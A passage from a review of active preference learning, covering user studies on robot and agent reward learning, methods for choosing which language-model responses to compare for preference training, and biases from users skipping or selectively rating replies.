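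The standard method starts from the demonstrations alone, so it may assign high confidence to wrong values for the neglected features and use its early questions to correct the error. Under the new starting belief, most of the uncertainty is about these features, so the same information-gain formula favours pairs of movements that differ in them.

The robot can also explain its question. It tells the person that it is uncertain about, say, the distance to the human, and asks them to focus on that feature. It then interprets the answer with a modified Bradley-Terry formula:

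$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\,[\phi_l(A)-\phi_l(B)]\right)}$$

Here φ<sub>*l*</sub> is the amount of feature *l* in a movement, *w*<sub>*l*</sub> is its weight, and β<sub>*l*</sub> is how much attention the person pays to it. After an explanation, the robot sets β to zero for every feature not mentioned in the explanation.

Merker and colleagues first tested this with simulated teachers in two tabletop scenes, each with four relevant features and four distractors. Each teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features. The score was the true reward of the 20 movements the robot ranked highest. Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the new starting belief beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The paper's headline figure of 30.8% is the largest gap in any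 combination. It occurred after four questions in a scene with a stove, where the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a sharp utensil pointed at them.

Explanations helped much less in these simulations. When the researchers added them to the standard method, performance levelled off lower than it did without them. When they combined explanations with the new starting belief, performance peaked early and then declined if the teacher had neglected only one feature. This happened because the squares of the weights can add up to at most 1, so if the weight for the neglected feature grows to 0.8, no other weight can exceed 0.6. The simulated user ignored everything except the feature in the explanation, so the answers contained no information about how to balance it against the other features.

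### When 12 people answered

In the user study, 12 people each answered 80 questions about the coffee mug. They did two tasks of ten questions each under all four combinations of the old or new starting belief, with or without explanations. The new starting belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions, by about the same amount. Using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate benefits.

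The result for explanations contradicts the simulations, where adding them to the standard method eventually made it worse. Real people were told to focus on one feature but may not have completely ignored the others, so their answers could still contain some information about the balance between features. People without guidance may also be less consistent than the simulated user, and so have more to gain from guidance. The study doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

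Participants found questions easier to answer when they came with explanations, and understood their purpose better. Their average workload score was about 17 out of 100 with explanations and 25 without. But they didn't feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the feature in the explanation, and another liked balancing the features without help.

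The researchers told participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person, and showed them three good examples before each set of questions. The answers therefore didn't really reflect the participants' own values, but they could be scored against a correct answer, as in a simulation. The demonstrations also came from a simulated teacher, and the researchers told the robot which feature that teacher had neglected. The study therefore shows that people can use the explanations, but not that the whole system would work with a person's own incomplete teaching.

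The participants watched simulated movements because a real robot would need a safety filter to carry out arbitrary ones. Merker and colleagues note that such a filter would let people see only acceptable behaviour, and cite evidence that reward models trained on such data assign too much reward to behaviour that people reject. This kind of human filtering improves safety but impairs learning.

### Judging imagined scenes

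ReQueST asks users to judge imagined behaviour. Rahtz and colleagues tested it with paid contractors instead of simulated users. The agent saw a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and had to collect up to three apples without falling off the edge. In another version, it had to avoid bumping into blocks that controlled its reward signal.

Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena so that the system could learn to generate video of it. One contractor then spent eight hours judging 500 generated clips of random behaviour. In the next round, one contractor spent two hours judging 200 clips that the system had optimised, half for high predicted reward and half for low. They rated how good each moment was, from −1 to 1, by drawing a curve with the mouse.

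In the arena with an edge, the resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent that moved at random ate one. A standard learning agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all from mistakes contractors made while exploring. So people could judge imagined scenes well enough to train a fairly competent agent.

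The curves were far more useful than the "good", "unsafe" and "neutral" labels of the original tests. With those labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so there were few "good" moments to learn from. A curve could also show the agent getting closer to an apple.

However, the contractors followed a scoring rule that required the reward to rise as the agent approached the nearest visible apple and to be negative near danger. The experiment therefore tested whether people could see what was happening in an imagined scene, not whether the system could discover what they valued. The researchers also checked the curves that a small reward model fitted worst and corrected the errors they found, so the final data was cleaner than what the contractors had drawn.

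Rahtz and colleagues describe the work as extremely monotonous, and contractors reported mild motion sickness from interface delays during one round. Much of this effort may have been unnecessary, because performance stopped improving after roughly 250 curves. The main results don't compare the optimised clips with an equal number of random ones, so they don't show how much the choice of clips contributed.

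### Language models as interviewers

Language models can write questions that people understand, which removes one of the problems Baum and Lang encountered. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested this with 388 people and GPT-4, which is now several generations old. They call the approach generative active task elicitation (GATE).

Each person spent five minutes describing their preferences in one of three areas: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. In some groups, GPT-4 invented examples for them to judge, such as an article about yoga and mental health. In others, it asked yes-or-no questions, or open ones such as which online communities they took part in and why. The remaining groups worked without GPT-4 during the session, and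 either wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for articles only, labelled existing examples. Everyone then judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 used the record of each person's session to estimate how likely they were to say "yes" to each case.

The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If it predicted "yes" with probability 0.8 and the person said "no", it scored 0.2. The researchers tracked the improvement minute by minute, so a method that learned quickly scored better than one that reached the same level only at the end.

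GPT-4's questions improved its predictions in all three areas, although for email addresses only the invented examples produced a statistically significant improvement. When the researchers took speed into account, the interviews beat the written paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs in every area, but not significantly for the moral questions. For articles, the interviews also beat labelling examples from a pool, and open questions did especially well. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

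For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs people had written than with no information about the person, though this may have been chance. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu".

Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews changed people's preferences. People who had talked to GPT-4 answered "yes" to each test question about as often as those who had only written a paragraph. This is reassuring, but each group had only 20 to 30 people, and the comparison would miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

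To test whether simulations could replace the participants, the researchers had GPT-4 answer as invented people with different interests and opinions. These simulated people matched real ones well for articles and email addresses, but not for moral questions, which depended most on people's values.

GPT-4 was instructed to ask a question that was informative and easy to answer, but it did not calculate which question would be most informative. Li and colleagues suggest adding an explicit measure of uncertainty. In OPEN, a system that Handa and colleagues introduced in 2024, a Bayesian calculation chooses the question, and a language model suggests the relevant features and puts the question into ordinary words. MAPLE, a 2025 system that Merker and colleagues cite, also uses language models to help select comparisons and make them easier to answer.

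### Options that change the choice

A readable set of options can still distort the answer. Suppose users are evenly split between a frank reply and a reassuring one. The assistant then adds a clumsier frank reply, which is worse than the original in every way but not clearly worse than the reassuring one. Under the Luce rule, a new option can only take choices from the others, so the original frank reply must get less than 50%. But adding an option like this sometimes makes the better version more popular, which marketing researchers call the *attraction effect*. Attempts to reproduce it have had mixed results. It appears more reliably when numbers describe the options than when people see pictures of them.

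The effect would mislead a system that relied on the Luce rule. If 60% of users now picked the original frank reply, 35% the reassuring one and 5% the clumsy one, the system would infer that the frank reply was better than the reassuring one by ln(60/35), or 0.54, although people had been evenly split between them before the clumsy reply was added. Language models can easily produce such decoys when they write several versions of one idea. The robot studies by Bıyık and Merker and their colleagues avoided the problem by asking about two options at a time.

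### Asking the same question again

People may not give the same answer twice, even to a clear question about two options. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants answered 60 questions, six of which appeared in every session. The second study asked these six twice per session. The researchers varied the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to notice.

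Some of the repeated questions had an obvious answer. In one, one patient would gain more years of life, had more elderly relatives to support and had waited longer than the other. At least 99% of answers to such questions agreed with the person's usual choice. People were less consistent on controversial questions, where participants disagreed with each other. According to the paper's summary, they departed from their usual choice around 10 to 18% of the time. The averages for the individual questions on which people clearly disagreed were between 10% and 14%.

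These percentages overstate people's consistency, because a person's usual choice is by definition the one they made at least half the time. Someone who chose at random would still match their own usual choice about 59% of the time over 20 repeats. If a person has an 86% chance of making their usual choice each time, two of their answers to the same question will differ about 24% of the time. One answer provides at most about 0.42 bits of information about the usual choice, instead of a full bit. Asking on three different days and taking the majority answer would raise reliability from 86% to about 95%, if the answers were independent.

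Boerstler and colleagues looked for the causes and found no sign that people changed their answers because they had rushed. On the controversial questions in the second study, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer on average. The number of features on which the patients differed also explained little. This bears on a proposal by Bıyık and colleagues to favour pairs that differ mainly in one feature, because people might find them easier to interpret. They had tested the idea only on simulated users.

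The closeness of the decision mattered more. The researchers used each participant's answers to estimate a weight for every feature, and scored each patient with those weights. On the controversial questions, people were less consistent when the two patients' scores were closer, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This broadly supports the Bradley-Terry model, in which people make more errors when choosing between options of similar value, though the support is weaker than it looks because the weights came partly from the same answers.

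It also creates a difficulty for active learning, because close decisions show most precisely how a person trades one feature against another. Participants answered the obvious questions almost perfectly reliably, but nearly all of them gave the same answers, which therefore reveal little about any individual. The solution for blurred digits, which was to accept whatever label the learner gave them, is hard to accept here because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the choice matters to the patients even when a participant is indifferent between them.

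The researchers also trained a separate model on each session. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible comparisons, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. Some disagreement is inevitable when a model learns from only 60 answers, and even models of an imaginary person who always followed the same rule agreed on 89%. The further drop to 80% suggests that real people change how they decide between sessions. The gap between 80% and 73% probably understates how much people differ, because the models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions and were therefore more accurate.

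Most of the other questions were random, and no learning system chose any of them. A system that looked for close decisions would probably get less consistent answers. The participants were also unusually diligent. The analysis included only 19 of the 30 people recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second, because the rest gave fewer than 300 answers. It also left out sessions in which someone failed an attention check. Doctors or kidney patients, who have a real stake in such decisions, might answer differently.

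Asking people for their reasons could help explain inconsistent answers. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), interviewers asked participants which features of a kidney patient mattered to them. They then built a comparison between two patients who differed only in two of those features, with each feature favouring a different patient, and encouraged participants to explain their choice. A language model could construct such questions too, and people's explanations might show whether they were indifferent, torn or confused.

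### Comparing the studies

The studies differ in what people had to do as well as in how many took part.

| Study | People in the analysis | Questions per person | Whose values the answers expressed | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues | 15 for simulated tasks, 12 for a real robot | 30 per task | Their own | Ease of questions, preference between final movements |
| Merker and colleagues | 12 | 80 | Objectives set by the researchers | Reward recovered, ease, workload |
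| Rahtz and colleagues | 20 to explore, one per round to judge | 500 or 200 clips | A scoring rule set by the researchers | Apples eaten, unsafe incidents |
| Li and colleagues | 388, in groups of 20 to 30 | As many as fitted into five minutes | Their own | Accuracy of predictions, mental effort |
| Boerstler and colleagues | 19 and 52 | Up to 600 | Their own | Consistency of repeated answers |

The small samples in the studies by Bıyık and Merker and their colleagues are less of a problem because each participant tried every method and so served as their own comparison. Twelve people can be enough to detect a large effect with this design, though not to show how much the effect varies across the population. The results from Rahtz and colleagues depend on the judgement of one contractor at a time. This matters less when the contractor is following a rule than it would if the system were learning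 personal values.

The choice of measure is a bigger limitation. Merker and colleagues could measure learning because they had told people what to want. Bıyık and colleagues let people use their own preferences, but then had to rely on ratings. Only Li and colleagues compared their method with other ways of collecting preferences by how well each predicted people's own later answers, and their system didn't calculate information gain. So none of the five studies shows that a system learns more about people's own values when it chooses questions by information gain than when it asks random ones. In the crowdsourced answers that Zhou and Biyik analysed, choosing by information gain had no such advantage. A direct test would ask the same people both kinds of question about their own values, and compare the two models on new questions a week later. It would also have to repeat some of the original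 questions to see how consistently people answer, since a model can't be expected to predict answers more reliably than people repeat them.

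## Language-model experiments: choosing which responses to compare

Experiments with language models compare actively chosen questions with random ones, using thousands of labels and testing the results on new data. But in most of these experiments, the labels come from another model.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop typical of this work. For each prompt, 30 language models each write a response. An ensemble of small networks, attached to one frozen language model, estimates the reward of every response and how uncertain each estimate is. A selection rule then picks two responses, and a judge decides which is better. The system retrains the ensemble on all the labels so far before the next batch of prompts.

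The labelled pairs can train a reward model, or they can train the assistant itself through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO defines the reward of a response *y* by how much more likely the assistant has become to write it than it was at the start:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}$$

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the assistant writes response *y*, and β sets the scale of the rewards. Training puts these rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the assistant so that the formula gives the judge's choices a higher probability. This makes the assistant more likely to write the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

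Machines write all the options here, but the selection is still pool-based because no model writes a response to make a question more informative. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) comes closer to query synthesis. It trains one model to write alternatives on which several reward models disagree, but it uses the disagreement to train the model rather than to choose questions for people.

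### Early disappointments

Christiano and colleagues compared their disagreement rule with random queries in simulated robot tasks and Atari games, using a program that knew the true score to answer the queries. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, count the rule as helping in about three quarters of the tasks. They then tried the idea on language, where it could save a lot of human labor. They estimated that one person would need more than four years of full-time work to make 100,000 comparisons of summaries.

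Their reward model could choose 4,096 comparisons from about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries that people had already judged. It repeatedly drew 16 pairs at random and picked the highest-scoring one. One score favoured pairs that the model predicted to be near-ties, another favoured pairs on which an ensemble disagreed, and a third relied on one randomly chosen member of the ensemble. None did significantly better than choosing at random.

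To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the people with a model whose answer probabilities they knew exactly. The ensemble's disagreement predicted its errors poorly, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36. They suspect that its members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained language model. The near-tie rule's weakness is that it also favours pairs on which people's answers are simply noisy, and in this data the noise was often large. Zhou and Biyik's PreferenceEKF later also gained nothing from choosing its questions when the answers were crowdsourced.

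### Too many questions about the same post

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, found another problem with information gain in the same Reddit data. Information gain assumes that the system updates its belief after every answer, but when many people label in parallel, the system has to choose a batch of comparisons at once. If it is unsure about one pair of summaries of a post, it is probably unsure about the other pairs for that post, so it fills the batch with them. The 93,000 comparisons covered only about 14,000 posts. In the batches that information gain selected, about 30% of the posts were repeats.

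Their remedy, BAL-PM, adds a reward for variety. The system picks the comparison with the highest value of

$$U + \beta\left[\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\right]$$

where *U* is the information gain and *x* is the prompt, described by *d* features that a language model supplies. *D*(*x*) measures how far the prompt is from its nearest neighbours in the whole pool, and *n*(*x*) counts how many prompts the system has already chosen from that neighbourhood. The function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. An unusual prompt therefore starts with a high score, and loses some of it each time the system picks a similar one. The count changes after every pick, so the system can avoid repeats without waiting for any answers.

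BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict people's choices equally well on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, a kind of text it had not trained on. Plain information gain again failed to beat random selection on Reddit, though it helped on the news articles. When Melo and colleagues switched to language models ten and twenty times larger, BAL-PM still needed about a third fewer labels on Reddit.

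A large saving in labels can reflect only a small improvement in the model's predictions. In the main Reddit test, the plotted log-likelihoods run only from about −0.63 to −0.61, so the model typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of 53% or 54%. More labels improve such a model slowly, so it takes thousands of them to match even a slight advantage. Melo and colleagues note that labellers agree only 60% to 75% of the time in data of this kind, which limits how well any model could do.

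They also warn that nonsensical prompts could score highly if they lie far apart in the feature space. This did little harm with a pool of real Reddit posts, but it would matter for a system that generated its own prompts.

### Nine ways to pick a pair

ActiveUltraFeedback goes through every prompt and chooses only which two responses to compare, whereas BAL-PM chooses which prompts to ask about. Melikidze and colleagues compared nine rules for choosing the two responses. Three came from research on the *dueling bandit*, a problem in which a learner finds the best of several options by repeatedly comparing two of them. Two were new and built on Geng and colleagues' (2025) *delta learning hypothesis* that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is.

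The researchers used each rule to build a data set from the same prompts, then trained one assistant and one reward model on each data set, starting from the same eight-billion-parameter model. The assistant's score is its average on four benchmarks, which cover school mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general chat. The table gives the gains over the untrained starting points, which scored 0.506 on the assistant benchmarks and 0.290 on the reward-model benchmark. The researchers count differences as significant if they are at least 0.008 on the assistant benchmarks or 0.02 on the reward-model benchmark.

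| Rule | Pair it selects | Responses judged per prompt | Gain for the assistant | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses and one of the other three | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | One response from a large model and one from a small model of the same family | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
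| InfoMax | The pair whose outcome is most uncertain | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | The best responses under two random draws of plausible rewards | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | The safest choice and its most dangerous rival | 2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS (new) | The best response under one random draw and the worst under another | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB (new) | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

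Suppose four replies about the dry cake have estimated rewards of 2.0 ± 0.3, 1.8 ± 0.3, 1.0 ± 1.2 and −1.0 ± 0.5. InfoMax compares the second with the third, because the second reply's chance of winning could range from 33% to 91%. MaxMinLCB compares the first with the third. DeltaUCB compares the first with the fourth, because the gap between them could be as large as 3.8. The first reply's estimated chance of winning that comparison is already about 95%, and InfoMax would rank this pair last of the six.

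So the rules that worked best for training the assistant choose comparisons whose results the system can mostly predict. Melikidze and colleagues attribute these rules' success to the quality of the training signal. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB find good responses but then compare two strong ones, and the assistant learns little from a label showing which is slightly better. DRTS and DeltaUCB pair a strong response with a much weaker one.

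Assistants trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either new rule beat assistants trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule or by the bandit rules. From this result, the paper claims that its rules need as little as a sixth of the labels. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match reward models trained on the full data set without active selection.

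These figures count only the labels a system would have to request. To compare so many rules, the researchers generated all 30 responses to every prompt and had the judge score them in advance, so the experiment itself did not reduce the number of labels. More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection came from the chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the responses.

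The results held up fairly well in further tests. On four collections of between 60,000 and 272,000 prompts, both new rules produced better assistants than the existing preference data for those prompts. The existing data still produced better reward models on two of the four collections, both of which included data curated for training reward models. When the researchers replaced DPO with two other training methods, the new rules stayed near the top, but random pairs also did remarkably well once there were enough of them. The weaker results from ordinary pairs may therefore be partly due to DPO.

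DeltaQwen's pairs produced the best assistant but by far the worst reward model. The method never queried the judge and instead assumed that the larger model's response was better. The assistant benchmarks evidently measure general competence, and an assistant can gain a lot of that without any new information about what anyone prefers.

### The case for moderate gaps

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, which appeared at a conference as *Active Reward Modeling*, argue that the best pairs for a reward model are neither obvious nor too close. They start from the *Fisher information*, a standard measure of how precisely data determine a model's weights. If Δ is the list of differences between two responses' features, and *p* is the predicted chance that the first one wins, a set of pairs contributes

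$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest for a tie and shrinks as the outcome becomes more predictable. The other factor grows as the responses become more different. With a single feature whose true weight is 1, the gap in reward equals the difference in the feature, so widening the gap lowers the first factor and raises the second. Their product is 0.0025 for a gap of 0.1, 0.20 for a gap of 1, and 0.17 for a gap of 5. It peaks at 0.44 for a gap of about 2.4, where the better response has a 92% chance of winning. The paper compares a pair with too large a gap to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which gives little information about how good either player is.

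With many features, the system also needs pairs that differ in different ways. D-optimal design picks the batch whose total information matrix has the largest determinant, which stays small if all the pairs differ in the same way. Shen and colleagues apply this to a neural network by treating the outputs of its second-to-last layer as the features.

They tested eight rules for choosing which responses to compare, using prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness and responses from three language models. Existing reward models judged the responses. Rankings improved faster and more steadily under the two versions of D-optimal design than under the other rules, which included one that selected near-ties and one that selected large gaps. The two versions also gave better results when the task was to pick a good response from 500 candidates. Small batches with frequent retraining worked best.

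All the rules improved when the system could compare responses to different prompts, such as a reply about a cake and a reply about a tax return. These comparisons are as easy as any other for a reward model because it scores each response. A person might reasonably wonder what such a comparison means, but the experiment didn't test that.

### The case for near-ties

Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule, which favours a large margin of error and a small estimated gap, on comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness that people had already judged. The reward model was a weighted sum of features from a frozen language model. They averaged their results over 50 random splits of the data.

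The rule predicted held-out human choices better than five alternatives. D-optimal design started well but improved little later on, while a rule that chose pairs only by the smallest estimated gap started slowly but nearly caught up. This makes sense because the winning rule's score combines margins of error with estimated gaps. Early on, the margins of error are large and determine which pairs it picks, while the estimated gaps matter more later.

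Zhao and Jun also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two other reward models generally rated the responses picked using Zhao and Jun's method higher, but its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of the differences could have been due to chance.

Looking only for small gaps worked badly on their artificial data, which contained 60 easy pairs that differed in many ways and 40 hard pairs that all tested nearly the same thing. The smallest-gap rule selected the hard pairs, so the labels gave too little information about the rest. After 20,000 labels it was far behind every other method, including random selection. The main experimental-design algorithm did best on this data, measured by how many pairs it had settled with confidence.

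### Do different goals explain the disagreement?

Some of the dispute is about wording, because two responses can be nearly tied either when they are near-copies or when they differ greatly but have equal value. In the formula that Shen and colleagues use, near-copies contribute almost nothing, while very different responses of equal value contribute the most. Zhao and Jun's rule also avoids near-copies, since the margin of error is small when the features barely differ. The two papers therefore disagree less than their headline claims suggest, and their main conflict is with the argument for comparing responses with large gaps in value.

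That conflict comes partly from different goals. Zhao and Jun aim to rank every pair correctly, while the delta rules are strongest at training an assistant. ActiveUltraFeedback partly tests this explanation, because it used each set of pairs to train both an assistant and a reward model to rank responses. DeltaQwen came first for the assistant and last for the reward model. InfoMax tied for last for the assistant but slightly outscored random selection for the reward model. The goal matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because DeltaUCB, which looks for large gaps, also trained the best reward model.

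Large gaps do not always help an assistant either. In *ACTIVEDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026) also trained assistants with DPO, and tested an earlier rule that relies partly on large estimated gaps. The rule did worse than random selection on Llama-2, one of their three language models. They suggest that such a rule works at first because many of the large gaps it predicts are wrong and the labels correct them, but that once the predictions are right, the labels only confirm what the assistant already does.

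The two experiments chose from different pools of responses. Melikidze and colleagues could draw on 30 models of very different quality, so a large gap usually meant that a good response was paired with a poor one. Lin and colleagues compared three responses from the assistant they were training. These probably differed much less, because model-written responses are often alike, especially when one model writes them all. A large gap may be useful only when the better response demonstrates something the assistant could not already do.

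Lin and colleagues get better results with a rule that ignores the gap and selects pairs that would move the assistant's parameters in a new direction. They also found that the best data depends on the assistant. One set of comparisons produced the best results for one version of a model and the worst win rate for another version, which had previously been trained on different examples.

Noisy labels are another reason to train an assistant on pairs in which one response is clearly better. DPO takes into account which response won, but not by how much. If people prefer one response 52% of the time, a single label has a 48% chance of training the assistant toward the less preferred one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) sets out a protocol that selects prompts on which several judges disagree and labels the pairs by the judges' average score, but removes ties and near-ties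 before training.

### Mixing checked labels with the model's own

Another way to save labels is to let the assistant supply some of them. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics and science questions. The assistant answers each question eight times, and the system marks a response with the most common final answer as preferred and a response with the rarest as rejected. If enough of the eight responses give the most common answer, the pair can go straight into training.

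An outside judge checks 300 pairs in each of four rounds. Some are pairs on which the assistant was least consistent. Others are pairs on which the assistant was consistent but the question was unlike those it had already answered correctly. These are included because an assistant can make the same mistake every time. With one of the two language models, 83% to 87% of the pairs in this second group were wrong, depending on the benchmark.

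That model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 24% to 44%, compared with 35% for random selection and 39% for the best competing rule. But most of the advantage seems to come from the extra data. When Xu and colleagues removed the self-labelled pairs and the new questions the assistant had written, accuracy was 36%. On all three benchmarks, this reduced version did worse than the best competing rule, which also used only checked labels.

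The paper supports mixing with a theorem. Suppose there are *N*ₒ checked labels and *N* self-made ones, of which a share ε are wrong at random. The shortfall of an assistant trained only on the checked labels is then at least

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{N(1-2\epsilon)^2}{N_o}}$$

times that of an assistant trained on both. With 300 checked labels and 1,000 self-made ones, a fifth of them wrong, the ratio is about 1.5. But the errors have to be random. If an assistant always reassures people about their cakes, it will consistently label reassurance as the better reply, and more self-made labels will only strengthen the habit. Agreement among an assistant's answers is good evidence in mathematics, where correct reasoning leads to one answer, but it is hardly evidence about what people value.

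The judge was GPT-5, which was given the correct answers, although the paper's title refers to "human-AI synergy". GPT-5 did about as well without the answers, and Xu and colleagues conclude that strong models can effectively replace human labellers. The experiment shows this only for questions with objective answers, which they list as a limitation.

### Whose preferences the labels express

| Experiment | Source of the labels | Main measure |
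|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, test against random queries | A program that knew the true score | Score of the trained agent |
| Gleave and Irving | People, from an existing data set | Prediction of other people's recorded choices |
| Melo and colleagues | People, from existing data sets | Prediction of other people's recorded choices |
| Shen and colleagues | Existing reward models | Ranking and choice of responses |
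| Zhao and Jun, real comparisons | People, from an existing data set | Prediction of recorded choices, and model judges' scores for chosen responses |
| Lin and colleagues | A reward model trained on people's choices | That kind of model's score for the assistant's responses |
| Melikidze and colleagues | A language model that scored truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness | Benchmarks for assistants and reward models |
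| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5 with the correct answers, and the assistant itself | Accuracy on reasoning questions |

The experiments with human labels suggest that a good selection rule can reduce the number of labels needed to predict a crowd's recorded choices, provided it avoids repetition and doesn't rely on a poor estimate of uncertainty. The labels already existed, so the rules only chose which ones to reveal, and nobody had to answer a set of questions that a system had picked for their difficulty. None of these experiments used the selected human labels to train a language assistant.

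The evidence for large gaps comes from a model judge with a fixed standard, so it is less relevant to human values than the benchmark scores suggest. DeltaUCB favours questions much like the earlier choice between a sensible reply and gibberish. Nearly every user would answer them the same way, so the labels help to train a competent assistant but hardly distinguish users who want frankness from those who want reassurance. A model judge can also compare a frank reply with a reassuring one, but its answer would reflect its own preference, which might be the opposite of the user's.

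## Human filtering: theory and retraining experiments

In the language-model experiments, the learner received an answer to every question it selected. In ordinary use, people skip questions, overlook options and decide which outputs go back into training. Farquhar's weights usually can't correct for this, because nobody knows how likely each person was to answer.

### Skipped questions

Suppose 200 users see the frank and the reassuring reply about the dry cake. Half of them want frankness and always answer. The other half want reassurance but skip 80% of queries, perhaps because they dislike being questioned. The assistant receives 100 votes for the frank reply, or 83% of the total, and 20 for the reassuring one. The Bradley-Terry formula then scores the frank reply higher by ln 5, or about 1.6, although users are evenly split. With 200,000 users, the frank reply would still get 83% of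 the votes, and the assistant's estimate would have less uncertainty.

A skip rate of 80% is low compared with what *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found for one coding assistant, whose users rated 0.6% of its replies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) also warns that the people who rate Claude's replies are a self-selected group.

If the assistant knows how often each group responds, it can weight each answer by one divided by its group's response rate. The 100 frank answers then count once each and the 20 reassuring ones count five times each, which restores the even split. The estimate becomes noisier because the 120 weighted answers are only about as precise as 67 equally weighted ones.

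The assistant can also treat a skip as a third answer. In this example, users who want frankness never skip, so a single skip shows that a user wants reassurance. But people also skip because they can't decide. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added questions about features to the usual comparisons. In its simulations, the system learned better when unsure users could say "I don't know" than when they had to answer. Including these "I don't know" responses in the system's model of the user made the results worse.

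Both repairs depend on response rates that the assistant can't observe. It sees 100 frank answers, 20 reassuring ones and 80 skips. Those figures also fit a population in which one user in six wants reassurance and everybody skips 40% of the time. The true share who want reassurance could be from 10% to 50%, depending on what the 80 silent users want, and a larger sample doesn't narrow that range. *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings* (2025) describes the same difficulty with hotel reviews and looks for estimates with the smallest worst-case error. Here that estimate would be 30%, which is wrong by at most 20 points.

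Outside information can narrow the range. Suppose half of all queries concern cakes and half concern failed marriages. Users answer every question about cakes but only 20% of those about marriages, and they want frankness in 80% of cake queries and 30% of marriage queries. Among the answers received, 72% favor frankness. If the assistant instead weights each topic's rate by its share of all queries, it gets the correct figure of 55%. This works only if, within each topic, skipping is unrelated to what the user wants.

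*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) applies this method to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using software to group conversations by topic. Unhappy users may respond more often even within a topic, so the best version adds rough prior estimates of how often thumbs-up ratings arrive and how heavily thumbs-down ratings outweigh them. The paper tests the method on conversations that GPT-4 had scored, with simulated users deciding which ones to rate. The raw ratings missed the true average by 25 to 43 percentage points, and the best version missed it by 4 to 13. Without the prior estimates, every Bayesian version missed by 22 to 33 points.

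Morandi and Viswanathan say that an operator can infer both quantities from the ratings. But the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up depends on both how many replies are bad and how readily unhappy users respond, so using it to estimate how readily they respond itself requires an assumption.

Developers can also learn from what users do without being asked, such as copying a reply. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that users copy a reply only when they like it and are inclined to act on it. Suppose users like 70% of factual answers and 70% of chatty replies, but copy 90% of the factual answers they like and only 10% of the chatty ones. There is then a 19% chance that the user liked an uncopied factual answer, and a 68% chance that they liked an uncopied chatty reply. A reward model that treats every uncopied reply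 as a failure will therefore score chatty replies too low.

Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to estimate how likely users are to like a reply and another to estimate how likely they are to copy a reply they like. It uses both estimates to interpret the uncopied replies. They prove that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. This assumes most of the problem is already solved, because the data directly show only how often users copy replies, which is the product of the two probabilities. If users copy 7% of chatty replies, they may like 70% and copy 10% of those, or like 10% and copy 70% of those. In tests with simulated copying, ImplicitRM did much better than treating uncopied replies as disliked, especially when users copied few of the replies they liked.

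### Options the person never considered

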